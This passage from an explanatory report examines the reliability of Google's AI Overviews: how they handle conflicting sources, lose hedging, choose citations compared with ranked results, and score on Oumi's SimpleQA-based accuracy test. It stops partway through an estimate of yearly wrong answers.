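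When a disagreement has no single right answer, a good summary should report both sides. Cattan and colleagues again provide the test closest to AI Overviews, in which they gave Gemini models real Google results. On questions with conflicting opinions or research, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a neutral account of the dispute 36.2% of the time. Its other answers often presented one view, or several with a strong lean towards one. When the researchers had the model first identify the kind of disagreement, the figure rose to 73.3%. An automated grader produced these scores and agreed with human judges on 89% of a sample. The model was a general version of Gemini from 2025, so the customised one in Search may behave differently.

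Merely asking a model to be cautious seems to help much less. In *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini wrote short reports on 100 contested subjects from web pages that disagreed. About 51% of the statements in these reports were supported by at least one page and contradicted by at least one. Detailed instructions to hedge and note conflicts lowered this only to 50%. However, the measure can treat "one source reports X and another reports Y" as two one-sided statements, so a balanced report could score badly.

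Liu and colleagues had more success when they showed models the specific conflicts in the models' answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of the 50 questions with flagged conflicts that it had first got wrong. It also gave wrong answers to 5 of the 171 that it had first got right. A model can therefore correct some errors from its sources if it checks the sources against one another, though Google has not said whether AI Overviews include such a check.

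Checking fails when misleading pages outnumber good ones. In one case, a model was asked whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore. It first chose the correct answer, that only importing and selling gum are illegal, but changed its answer after several authoritative-looking pages said that chewing was illegal too. The system in the worked example fails similarly when seven pages are wrong.

### How wording loses its caution

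A summary can draw on the right page and still mislead if it drops the page's qualifications. For example, it might turn "the patients in this trial improved" into the broader claim "the treatment works". Journalists and scientists also overgeneralise in this way, so a ranked page may already contain the exaggeration. A model that overgeneralises while summarising a careful page adds a new error.

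Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They checked whether each summary broadened the original conclusions by turning a result about particular people into a general rule, putting a past result into the present tense, or turning a finding into a recommendation. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original texts.

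The researchers also compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made broad conclusions more likely. *Generics in science communication* (2026) offers a possible reason, which is that language models may rate sweeping statements as more credible than they should. Peters and Chin-Yee did not test Gemini or check whether the broader claims were false. Their study shows that many models remove limits authors put on their findings, but not how often AI Overviews do so.

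Huang and colleagues measured cautious wording in AI Overviews and in GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model. Words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of GPT-4o-mini's text without search, 1.5% with search, and 1.0% of the text in AI Overviews. The share was 60% lower in AI Overviews than in GPT-4o-mini without search, but that gap includes the effect of every other difference between the two companies' products. The 40% drop within GPT-4o-mini is a better estimate of the effect of search.

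The drop in tentative words is not necessarily a fault, since a model that has just looked up a date has less reason to write "perhaps". Words of certainty, such as "always", also became rarer, falling from 1.0% of the text without search to 0.5% in overviews. Tentative words fell more steeply, so the balance still shifted towards confidence. In education, history and business, overviews and GPT-4o-mini with search hedged about equally.

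Huang and colleagues conclude that AI search presents information more confidently than its sources justify. Their figures on wording can't establish this, because they compared one system's answers with another's, not with the cited pages. Peters and Chin-Yee did compare summaries with their sources, but they tested other models and only scientific texts. AI Overviews probably lose some of their sources' caution, but neither study measured how much.

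### Which links Google attaches

A reader who follows a link can discover an error that got through the earlier steps. When Walters and colleagues asked models for an answer with a source, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with only 6 of the 694 citations attached to up-to-date answers. A featured snippet could not contradict its linked page in this way, because Google copied the snippet's words from that page.

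AI Overviews may behave differently. Xu and colleagues found that when cited pages failed to support a claim in an overview, the pages usually just didn't mention it. Google's guide suggests that it may search for pages that agree with a sentence the model has already written. If so, the links could hide an error instead of exposing it. If an overview gave the lake's depth as 212 metres, such a search would find the three pages with the misprint and miss the seven with the correct depth. A reader who checked the links would then be more confident in the wrong figure.

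## Which sources AI Overviews cite, compared with the ranked results

Researchers disagree about whether AI Overviews cite better or worse websites than the ranked results below them. Aral and colleagues found that overviews cited more low-credibility sites, while Xu and colleagues found that they cited more credible sites than the first page as a whole. Grossman and colleagues found that overviews and ranked results had few pages in common, and that overviews were less likely to cite government and educational sites. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the teams compared overviews with different lists of results and could rate only some of the sites.

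### How the three teams compared sources

Aral and colleagues ran 11,372 English-language searches in autumn 2024 in the seven countries that then had overviews, and again in 243 countries between August and November 2025. The study's headline figure of 2.8 million results counts each search once per country in each round, so it describes the same 11,372 searches run 250 times. Nearly nine in ten of the searches came from three public collections of questions and searches that people had typed into Google, Bing or the question-and-answer site Quora.

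The researchers rated the sites using Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets, and merged its medium and low grades into one "low credibility" group. They report that overviews cited significantly more sites from this group than the ranked results did. "Significantly" means only that chance is an unlikely explanation. With this many results, even a very small difference would be statistically significant.

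Over 40 days in March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues collected 55,393 trending US searches from Google's public lists and submitted them from Virginia. About half concerned sport. For the 7,583 searches that returned an overview, they scored the sites on PC1, a scale from 0 to 1 that combines several expert and public ratings of news sites. Reuters scores 1.000, the New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407.

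Grossman and colleagues ran 11,500 searches on 7 and 8 December 2025, including everyday searches, shopping queries, debate questions and requests for local services. They compared the exact pages in each list for the 7,439 searches where overviews, ranked results and the Gemini 2.5 Flash model all returned sources. They looked mainly at each site's popularity and type, and rated credibility only for a separate set of searches about politicians.

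### Why the credibility results conflict

Xu and colleagues' main result is that sites in overviews scored 0.732 on average, compared with 0.611 for sites on the first page. They counted every link Google showed on the first page, about 32 per search rather than the familiar ten. Half of these links led to user-generated content, meaning posts and videos on platforms such as Facebook, Reddit and YouTube, compared with 14.2% in overviews.

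Links like these lower the average without making the other results worse. For example, if ten news pages average 0.75 and Google adds ten Facebook posts at 0.407 each, the average falls to 0.58, even though the news pages are unchanged.

The researchers tested how much the length of the list mattered by repeating the comparison with only the highest links on the page.

| First-page links counted | Sites in overviews | Sites on the first page |
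|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| All links | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The overview scores vary a little because each row covers only searches with a rated site in both the overview and the ranked links. Overviews score slightly lower than the first one, three or five links, and higher only when the comparison includes links further down. Searchers click mostly near the top of the page, so the upper rows better reflect what they would have read without an overview. The gap of 0.037 in the top row is small, about a quarter of the difference between the scores for Reuters and the New York Times.

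Aral and colleagues appear to have counted only the ordinary results with a text extract, of which Google shows about ten. The large advantage that Xu and colleagues found for overviews mostly disappears when the comparison is with a list that short. This brings the two studies' findings much closer, but doesn't fully explain why Aral and colleagues found a disadvantage.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the rating scale may be responsible, because Media Bias/Fact Check sorts outlets into broad classes while PC1 gives each outlet its own score, but their own data count against this. They repeated the whole-page comparison with three other scales, each time using only sites that both PC1 and the other scale had rated. A positive number means overviews scored higher.

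| Other scale | Gap on that scale | Gap on PC1, same sites |
|---|---|---|
| Media Bias/Fact Check | +0.106 | +0.133 |
| Lasser, also based on ratings of news sites | +0.013 | +0.008 |
| Burdisso, based on links between news sites | −0.007 (could be chance) | +0.005 |

The scales have different ranges, so the sizes in the middle column are not strictly comparable. Still, the advantage for overviews is almost as clear on Media Bias/Fact Check as on PC1. The result depends far more on which sites have a rating than on which scale supplies it. As the last column shows, the advantage on PC1 shrinks from 0.133 to 0.008 or less when the comparison includes only sites on the Lasser or Burdisso lists. Sites on those two lists have much higher average scores, so the lists probably leave out most social platforms.

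Many sites have no rating. Aral and colleagues could rate only 18.7% of the sites in overviews and 20.8% of those in the ranked results. Their searches were mostly general questions, which often bring up hospital, shop, encyclopedia and hobby sites that a guide to news outlets doesn't cover. Xu and colleagues could score 60.4% of overview links and 48.6% of first-page links, presumably because trending searches bring up more news. Neither result is much evidence about the unrated sites.

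Google also changed its model between the studies, so overviews may have improved. Gemini 3 became the default in January 2026, after Aral and colleagues had finished and before Xu and colleagues started. *Gemini 3 impact on AI Overviews* (Deda, 2026), from the search-marketing company SE Ranking, reported that nearly half of the cited websites changed after the switch and that the average overview cited 32% more sources. The turnover alone is weak evidence of improvement, because overview sources change a good deal even when the model stays the same.

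In two narrower comparisons, the ranked results did slightly better. In Grossman and colleagues' searches about American politicians, 11.4% of the rated sources in overviews had medium or low credibility, compared with 10.6% in the ranked results. On health questions, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that ranked pages scored slightly higher on four of six measures of page quality. The evidence suggests that overviews cite sites about as credible as the top few ranked results, or possibly slightly less so. Overviews look much better only when compared with a long first page that includes many social media links.

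### How many sources the two lists share

Grossman and colleagues found that 18% of the pages in either the overviews or the ranked results appeared in both, a measure called Jaccard similarity. Overviews averaged 9.2 sources and the ranked lists 8.8, so a typical pair had nearly three pages in common. The overlap was highest for debate questions, at 24%, and lowest for shopping keywords, at 8%.

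The overlap between overviews and Google's ranked results is low, but the two lists are still related. The researchers compared lists using a measure that gives more weight to matches near the top and scores identical lists as 1. Overviews and Google's ranked results scored 0.23 across the full set of searches, while Google's and Bing's ranked results scored 0.14 on a sample of 100. Overviews thus resemble Google's ranking more than Bing's results do. Overviews had even less in common with the Gemini model than with the ranked results, although a version of Gemini writes them.

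The overlap is larger when researchers compare websites instead of single pages, because two different pages from the BBC then count as a match. Xu and colleagues found that 48.0% of the websites cited in an overview also appeared among the first ten links, and 70.2% appeared on the first page.

For *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) ran 4,706 queries in September 2025, including real Bing searches, questions people had put to ChatGPT, and questions about politics, science and products. On average, 53% of the websites in an overview were missing from Google's top ten results, close to the 52% missing from the first ten links in Xu and colleagues' data, which came from different searches. Of the websites in Kirsten and colleagues' data, 27% were missing even from the top hundred.

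Industry estimates are less consistent. Search Engine Journal reported that the marketing company BrightEdge, using its own searches and methods, found an overlap of only about 17% between AI Overview citations and the top ten results.

Query fan-out is the most likely reason that so many cited sources are missing from the ranked results. It would also explain why looking further down the results turns up only some of them.

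The sites that overviews cite from outside the first page of results are not obviously worse. In Xu and colleagues' data, they averaged 0.757 on PC1, compared with 0.724 for sites on the first page, and only 3.4% of the links to them led to user-generated content, compared with 18.5% for first-page sites. However, searchers who scroll down to check an overview will often find different publishers, and may not realise that the answer came from somewhere else.

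### Government, educational and popular sites

Grossman and colleagues listed every source that any of the three systems had returned for a search, then estimated how a site's characteristics changed its chance of appearing in an overview instead of the ranked results. Government sites and .edu sites (mostly American universities and colleges) were significantly less likely to appear in overviews. Sites with security threats were not significantly more likely to appear in them.

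Huang and colleagues found no such shift in their 11,000 searches, where government and institutional sites made up roughly 7% to 9% of sources in both lists. Both results can be right, because Huang and colleagues counted raw shares, while Grossman and colleagues compared sites within the same search and adjusted for the sites' popularity and other characteristics. The two studies also grouped sites differently. The loss of official sources is therefore probably modest overall, though it may matter on particular subjects. For example, in searches about members of Congress, congress.gov appeared less often in the overviews than in the ranked results.

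The studies also disagree about popular sites. Aral and colleagues found that overviews linked more often than ranked results to the world's 1,000 most popular sites and less often to smaller ones, which they warn could concentrate traffic among a few publishers. Studies by Grossman and colleagues and by Kirsten and colleagues found the opposite.

| Links to the 1,000 most popular sites | Overviews | Ranked results |
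|---|---|---|
| Grossman and colleagues, all sources | 36.5% | 37.8% |
| Grossman and colleagues, first source only | 40.0% | 52.7% |
| Kirsten and colleagues, all websites | 34% | 38% |

Ranked results tend to put a famous site first, and AI Overviews do so less often. The difference is much larger for this first source, which readers are most likely to notice, than over the whole list, where it is slight.

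Different popularity lists may explain part of the conflict. Aral and colleagues used a list from the network company Cisco that ranks sites by how often devices look up their addresses. Grossman and colleagues used Tranco, a ranking designed for academic research. Geography may matter too, because Google adapts its ranked results to the searcher's country, and a newspaper well known in Finland may rank low on a worldwide list. If overviews in Finland drew on international sites for the same English query, they would look more concentrated on popular sites than the ranked results. Kirsten and colleagues searched from only two countries, and Grossman and colleagues mainly from one American city.

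Two of Aral and colleagues' results also seem to conflict. They report that overviews linked less often to sites outside Cisco's top million, but 23.3% of the websites in overviews were missing from that list, compared with 21.2% of those in the ranked results. Both could be true if the percentages count each website once and the result about links is an average over searches. For American searches, the evidence that overviews favour slightly less popular sites is stronger than the evidence for the opposite.

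Publishers' choices may affect which sites appear. Website owners can block Google-Extended to keep their pages out of Gemini's training and its cited sources. Google says that this does not affect AI Overviews, but Grossman and colleagues found that sites that blocked Google-Extended were significantly less likely to appear in overviews than in ranked results. The New York Times, Yelp and IMDb were among those cited less often in overviews. The study doesn't show that blocking was the cause, because the sites that block may differ in other ways, such as having more pages behind a paywall. If blocking is the cause, overviews cite some well-known publishers less often for a reason unrelated to quality.

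### User-generated content and Google's own sites

AI Overviews cite less user-generated content than the ranked results in both studies that measured it directly. The size of the difference again depends on which ranked results are used for comparison. It was nearly 36 percentage points in Xu and colleagues' study, which used a long first page of results, but only about five in Huang and colleagues' study, which used the nine or ten ordinary results.

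The gap was especially large for Reddit, Facebook and Quora. In Huang and colleagues' sample, Reddit appeared in the ranked results for 42% of searches and in overviews for 7%. The figures were 36% and 10% for Facebook, and 24% and 8% for Quora. If the overview figures are shares of all searches, they understate how often overviews cite these platforms, because only 57.8% of searches had an overview. Counting only those searches would raise Reddit's overview figure to about 12%, still far below 42%.

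The sources that overviews cite also vary by subject. Xu and colleagues found that user-generated content made up 10.7% of overview links on health and 28.9% on beauty and fashion, although the beauty figure comes from only 52 links. In science, the share was 15.3% in overviews and 56.2% on the first page of results. Overviews had a lower share than the first page on all 19 subjects studied.

Grossman and colleagues found that overviews cited google.com and YouTube, which Google owns, more often than the ranked results did, but cited most other large sites less often. YouTube was also the most cited site in Xu and colleagues' overviews, with 5.5% of all links, ahead of Wikipedia with 4.4%. Search Engine Journal reported figures from the search-marketing company Ahrefs showing that YouTube supplied 18.2% of the overview citations that did not rank in Google's top hundred for the same search.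 Writers could therefore disagree about whether overviews rely more or less on user-generated content than the ranked results do, depending on whether they have YouTube or Reddit in mind.

The citations alone can't show whether Google favours its own sites. YouTube has a huge number of videos on practical subjects, and fan-out searches such as "how to remove weeds by hand" may lead to them more often than the original question would. Google also tends to show videos in separate boxes on the results page, so a study that counts only the ordinary ranked links will miss those videos and understate how often YouTube appears in conventional search. Grossman and colleagues' result is good evidence that readers of overviews see more links to Google's sites than they would in the ordinary list, but weaker evidence that Google gives those sites special treatment.

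### Repeated and reworded searches

Two people who type the same question at the same moment may get overviews with different sources. Grossman and colleagues tested this by running each of 100 searches twice at the same time, on a simulated phone and a simulated desktop, in New Jersey and Texas. They also made trivial edits to 200 searches, such as changing "what is" to "what's" or "United States" to "U.S.", or adding a question mark. The table shows how similar the two lists of sources were, on a scale where 1 means identical and matches near the top count for more.

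| Change between the two searches | Overviews | Ranked results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Different city | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Phone and desktop | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Trivial rewording | 0.49 | 0.74 |

Overviews were less stable than ranked results in every row. Results vary by chance even when the search is identical, so the effect of rewording is the drop from the first row to the last. That drop is 0.20 for overviews and 0.12 for ranked results, though the comparison is rough because the last row uses different searches. Searching from another city made almost no difference to either list.

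Automating the searches doesn't seem to have caused the instability. When one of the researchers ran the searches by hand from a signed-in Google account, the score for identical searches rose only to 0.73 for overviews and 0.89 for ranked results.

The gap widens over time. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their searches after two months, the two sets of overviews had only 18% of their pages in common, compared with 45% for the ranked results. Xu and colleagues compared the results of trending searches that came up again on a later day. In 96% of cases, an overview either appeared both times or was absent both times. When one appeared both times, the two versions shared an average of 16% of their combined sources, and the list of links was identical in 0.24% of cases. Some of this turnover is desirable, because a good answer should change with the news.

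When Grossman and colleagues reworded queries, overviews whose sources changed more also tended to change more in wording, with a correlation of 0.62. The facts may stay the same when the wording changes, but Kirsten and colleagues found that for some AI search systems, up to 27% of answers to questions that called for "yes", "no" or "neither" changed within five minutes.

An overview's sources can change when the same search is repeated, which limits what an audit can prove. One screenshot is poor evidence of what other people saw. A bad source may appear for one reader and not the next, which makes it harder for the public to notice the problem and for Google to confirm that it has fixed it. This variation doesn't fully explain the low overlap between overviews and ranked results, though, because two runs of the same overview share far more pages than an overview shares with the ranked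 results.

### How widely overviews spread their citations

Ranked lists nearly always contain about ten results, while the number of sources in an overview varies with the question. Kirsten and colleagues found that overviews typically cited nine sources, but a tenth cited 17 or more. The 15% that cited two or fewer tended to answer short factual questions, such as one about the motto of Alabama State University. Overviews for open questions, such as "What jobs will AI agents replace?", sometimes cited more than 30.

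In Xu and colleagues' data, overviews drew on a broader mix of sites across many searches than the first page did. The five most common sites supplied 20.0% of overview links and 47.0% of first-page links. For the hundred most common sites, the shares were 57.1% and 72.3%. Part of the difference again comes from social platforms, a handful of which supplied half of the first-page links.

An overview can cite a broad mix of sources and still give a narrow answer. Aral and colleagues used a language model to measure how much the sentences in each overview differed in meaning from one another, and did the same for the extracts in the ranked list. Overviews had less variety on every subject. The result held when the researchers used software to paraphrase the results for a quarter of the searches, so it doesn't simply reflect the overviews' uniform style. Some loss of variety can help the searcher.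 A search for "mercury" may return ranked pages about both the planet and the metal, and an overview that covers only the one the searcher meant will be narrower and more useful. Researchers can't tell from this measure whether an overview is narrower for that reason or because it leaves out a serious point of view.

People who search in different languages see almost entirely different sources. For *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026), Li, Guan and colleagues translated 500 real English searches from Bing into Chinese and submitted both versions to Google and to Baidu, China's largest search engine. They collected the results from Milan in June and July 2026. Baidu returned too few AI answers in English to analyse, so the comparison covers Google in English, Google in Chinese and Baidu in Chinese.

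| | Google, English | Google, Chinese | Baidu, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches with an AI answer | 97.0% | 97.6% | 82.0% |
| Websites shown per answer | 16.7 | 18.6 | 15.0 |
| Share of citations from the most cited site | 5.5% | 6.6% | 27.1% |
| Concentration (Gini coefficient) | 0.462 | 0.500 | 0.895 |

The Gini coefficient is 0 if an engine cites every site equally often and approaches 1 if a few sites receive nearly all the citations. Google spread its citations about as widely in one language as in the other. Baidu relied heavily on its own services, including its encyclopedia and question-and-answer site, and favored them much more than Google favored YouTube.

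Google's English and Chinese overviews together cited 5,341 sites, but only 179 appeared in both languages. This overstates the difference somewhat, because Li and colleagues counted the English and Chinese editions of Wikipedia as separate sites. The answers themselves were fairly close in meaning, with typical similarity scores between 0.70 and 0.81 out of 1 across the three pairs of sets. Similar answers aren't necessarily correct, and the study didn't rate the sources. Because the two languages shared so few sites, English-language findings about credible or popular sites may not apply to overviews in other languages. Li and colleagues did not collect ranked results, so their study can't show whether the sites in conventional search results differ as much between languages.

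### Pages written by AI

An AI Overview can cite a page written by another AI system. The page may be accurate, but it may also contain the same kinds of errors as overviews, and a reader who follows the link may mistake the page for an independent human source.

AI systems may favour such pages. Grossman and colleagues cite several laboratory studies in which AI retrieval systems, choosing from a fixed set of documents, preferred AI-generated text. This may be because language models tend to state the subject plainly and keep to it, which makes their text easy for retrieval software to match with a question. Wan and colleagues' finding that models favour obviously relevant passages would fit this explanation. But a laboratory collection lacks most of the signals that Google uses to rank real pages, such as links from other sites, so the preference may be weaker or absent in practice.

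For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four chatbots (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity) 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the text of the pages the chatbots cited through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. Pangram classified about 16% of the cited pages as AI-generated, with the highest share on environmental questions. The study did not include AI Overviews or compare the chatbots with ranked results. The 16% could reflect a tendency to select AI text or simply the amount of it on the web.

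*Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the most direct evidence on overviews, found that they cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even after the researchers adjusted for each document's rank. The difference was greatest among highly ranked documents. The study used real searches on health, money and similar subjects, for which Google says it applies stricter standards.

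However, it came mainly from cited pages that were not among the search results the researchers had retrieved. This leaves two possible explanations. The model that writes overviews may be biased toward machine-written text, or fan-out may produce narrow searches for which AI-written pages are especially common, because publishers can use AI to make a separate page for every variation of a question. In the second case, the model need not be biased, and Google could reduce the problem by improving its ranking for those narrow searches.

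*AI Overviews Cite AI-Generated Content More Than Human Writing*, a study by the search-marketing company Ahrefs, found almost no correlation (0.017) between the amount of AI text on a page and its position among an overview's sources. Ahrefs concludes that Google neither rewards nor penalises AI content when it selects sources. But the correlation covers only pages that overviews had already cited, so it can't show whether AI-written pages were more likely to be chosen.

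Ahrefs also reports that 87.8% of the cited pages were at least partly AI-assisted. This figure is far higher than Allaham and Diakopoulos's 16% because it includes pages where a person used AI for only some of the text. In a separate sample of 900,000 new web pages, Ahrefs found AI-generated content in 74%. If most new pages contain some AI text, both overviews and ranked results will include many of them, whether or not Google's systems favour machine writing.

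## Error rates: correct answers and supported claims

An overview can cite credible websites and still be wrong, so rating its sources doesn't measure its accuracy. The best-known measurement of accuracy comes from Oumi, a start-up that makes tools for building and checking AI models. At the request of The New York Times, Oumi put 4,326 factual questions to Google in October 2025 and again in February 2026. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), The Star's reprint of the Times article from April, reports that overviews were right 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, after Google had introduced a newer Gemini model. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that their links did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

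According to these figures, overviews became more accurate but also harder to check. The accuracy figures are reasonable evidence about one kind of question. The figures on links are less reliable because they come from a small part of the sample.

### How Oumi ran the test

The questions came from SimpleQA, a set that OpenAI released in 2024 to test how well language models recall facts. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), human annotators wrote short questions with one unchanging answer, such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno), and supplied a web page as evidence. A second annotator then answered each question without seeing the first answer, and the researchers kept the question only if the two answers matched.

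*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes how Oumi used software to enter each question into Google, trying several times if no overview appeared, and save the overview and the passages its links pointed to. Oumi then used GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to compare the overview with SimpleQA's answer, and its own model, HallOumi++, to assess whether the linked passages supported each claim.

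Oumi excluded most of the searches, keeping an overview only if every link pointed to a specific passage and the software could find that passage on the page. In February, 1,609 of the 4,326 searches (37%) met both conditions.

| Overviews assessed in February 2026 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 630 | 39% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 842 | 52% |
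| Incorrect | 137 | 9% |

"Correct" refers only to the answer to the question asked. If the question was about the year of an event, an overview that gave the right year and the wrong city would still count as correct. The support test covers every claim, so an unsupported claim may be a side detail rather than the answer.

Some wrong answers came from poor sources. Oumi asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, and the overview said 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. The overview linked to a Facebook page that didn't mention the opening, a travel blog that was vague about it, and a Wikipedia article that gave both years. Across the test, Facebook was the second most cited source and Reddit the fourth. But overviews cited Facebook only slightly more often when they were wrong (7%) than when they were right (5%), so The Star's figures are weak evidence that such links cause errors.

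In other cases, Google found a good page but the model misread it. One overview stated that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joining the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but linked to the organisation's website, which lists him as a member. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a similar mistake, in which an overview named the Neuse as the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. The correct answer was the Little River, and Google had found the right tourism website. A searcher who opened either website would probably have got the right answer, so these errors came from the summary, not the ranking.

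### Whether the links really got worse

The rise from 37% to 56% comes from just 158 questions, the ones for which Oumi had usable overviews in both rounds.

| The same 158 questions | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

The Times described 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers, but in Webb's breakdown they are shares of all 158 answers. As shares of the correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%, so the rise is about the same either way. That rise is about 30 questions, too many to attribute to chance. Wrong answers fell by about eight, which could be chance in a sample this small, though accuracy also improved in the larger sample.

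It is less clear that Google's sourcing deteriorated. An overview fails the test if a single claim lacks support, so longer overviews fail more often even when each claim is as well supported as before. If each claim independently had a 90% chance of being supported, an overview with three claims would pass 73% of the time and one with six would pass 53%. Webb does not compare the length of the overviews in the two rounds.

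Oumi also checked claims against the linked passages, not the whole pages. If a page gave a musician's birthplace two paragraphs below the linked passage, HallOumi++ would mark the birthplace as unsupported. Webb acknowledges that Google's model may use more of a page than the linked passage, as well as pages it doesn't cite. A change in how Google chooses passages could therefore have raised the figure even if the pages supported the answers as well as before.

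Counting individual claims avoids the problem of length. The 1,609 overviews from February contained 4,876 claims, about three each, and the linked passages supported 67% of them. In the incorrect overviews, the passages still supported about half of the claims. A reader who checks one claim in an incorrect overview may well find it supported and trust the rest.

### Google's objections

Google told the Times that the study had "serious holes". In *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, Ortiz (2026) reports the company's fullest reply, that SimpleQA is old and full of errors, that its questions don't resemble real searches, and that Oumi used one AI system to grade another. The Decoder adds that the questions are unusually hard because OpenAI selected them for difficulty.

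Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty. They had another annotator answer 1,000 questions, and an automated grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. The researchers reviewed all 56 and found that the question was at fault in 28 cases. Some questions were ambiguous, some had more than one right answer, and for others reputable sources disagreed. History.com and Wikipedia, for example, give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. If overviews were marked wrong on every faulty question, those questions would account for about three of the nine percentage points of error.

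In *SimpleQA Verified*, Google researchers Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) removed more questions, cutting the set to 1,000. At one stage they dropped 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted. That percentage overstates the share of such questions in the full set, because they had already favoured questions that leading models got wrong, and a model is more likely to "fail" a question whose official answer is mistaken. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score without web search rose from 54.0% to 58.4% after this cleaning and after they allowed a reasonable range for numerical answers.

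Oumi's answer to this objection is weak. Webb points out that each Gemini model's scores on the original and cleaned sets are within about three points of each other, implying that the errors hardly matter. But the scores are similar because Haas and colleagues removed easy questions as well as faulty ones. Their last step was to discard questions that all the leading models they tried could answer, to make the set hard again. This brought Gemini 2.5 Pro back down to 55.6%, close to its 55.1% on the original set.

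Using an AI grader is less of a problem than it sounds, because GPT-5 only had to compare each overview with the answer on file. In the check by Wei and colleagues, 15 of the 56 answers marked wrong were right, so grading mistakes lowered the score by 1.5 percentage points. GPT-5 is newer and may grade better, but overviews are long, and long answers are harder to grade. Haas and colleagues describe a question about how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify in an hour. The official answer is 200, and a model that answered three a minute, or 180 an hour, got inconsistent marks.

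HallOumi++'s task was harder, because judging support takes more interpretation than matching an answer. Oumi checked it by hand on 25 accurate overviews and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. The sample is small, but error rates close to these could not produce a finding that a third of all claims lack support. The decision to check only the linked passages probably affected that finding more.

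If faulty questions and grading mistakes counted against overviews as often as they did in that check, the true error rate on these questions would be between 4% and 5% instead of 9%. This is a rough lower estimate, because an overview also gets credit when it repeats a wrong official answer.

The difficulty of the questions affects how to interpret the result more than whether it is correct. OpenAI's annotators could keep a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. Most of those answers came from versions of GPT-4, and SimpleQA is designed for models without web access. Facts that are hard for a model to recall may still be easy to look up, and Wikipedia was a source for roughly 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. In Google's tests, Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time on its own, about three times the rate Oumi found for overviews. The two tests may not have used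 the same questions, but the gap is consistent with Google's statement that retrieval makes overviews more accurate than the model alone.

Google selects test questions in a similar way. Its benchmark in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) starts with questions that reflect the interests of many users, then keeps only those that are difficult for models. This is a sensible way to compare strong models, because a test they all pass can't distinguish between them. But scores on such tests don't measure everyday error rates.

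Google's best objection is that few people search for the kinds of facts tested in SimpleQA. The benchmark includes 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and others about the vehicle registration codes of Indian districts. Maarten Sap, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that the objection was "somewhat valid", but he defended independent tests and Oumi's use of the ordinary search page, which is the only way outsiders can access AI Overviews.

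Overviews probably do better on well-known facts than on SimpleQA's obscure ones, but they may not do better on real searches overall. SimpleQA leaves out questions whose answers change, requests for advice, and questions that need a long answer. Hu and colleagues found that even with web search, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 64.6% of their questions about changing facts correctly. Nobody outside Google knows how common each kind of search is, so the everyday error rate could be lower or higher than 9%. Oumi's result is best read as the error rate for obscure, settled facts, on searches where an overview appeared with links that the software could follow.

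### Tests of newer models

The names "Gemini 2" and "Gemini 3" are simplified descriptions of what Oumi tested. Google has said it sends the hardest questions to a stronger model, so two overviews produced on the same day could come from different models. The Decoder thinks the Gemini 3 model in the February test was probably Flash, a less capable version.

Google has changed models several times since then. Southern (2026), in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*, reports that the model also answers the hardest questions in AI Overviews. No accuracy test of its overviews appears to have come out by early December.

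The closest thing to a later test is *Google Search* (2026) by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media and technology for families. Between 19 May and 1 July, its researchers ran more than 2,600 prompts through AI Overviews and AI Mode on accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15. The prompts included 278 on historical facts and 280 on recent events. They found that each feature's answers to the same question varied between searches, and that both features presented right and wrong answers with the same confidence.

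Most of the prompts were about risks to children, such as mental health crises and deepfakes, so the test can't supply a general error rate. But its finding about repeated searches affects how to read Oumi's figures. If the same question can get a right answer in one search and a wrong one in the next, 91% is an average over single attempts, and a question that was answered correctly might be answered incorrectly in another search, or the reverse.

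### How many wrong answers a year?

Several news reports turned Oumi's percentage into a number of wrong answers. The calculation multiplies the number of Google searches by the share that show an overview, and then by the share of overviews that are wrong. Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, assumes that half of them show an overview and that 9% of overviews are wrong:

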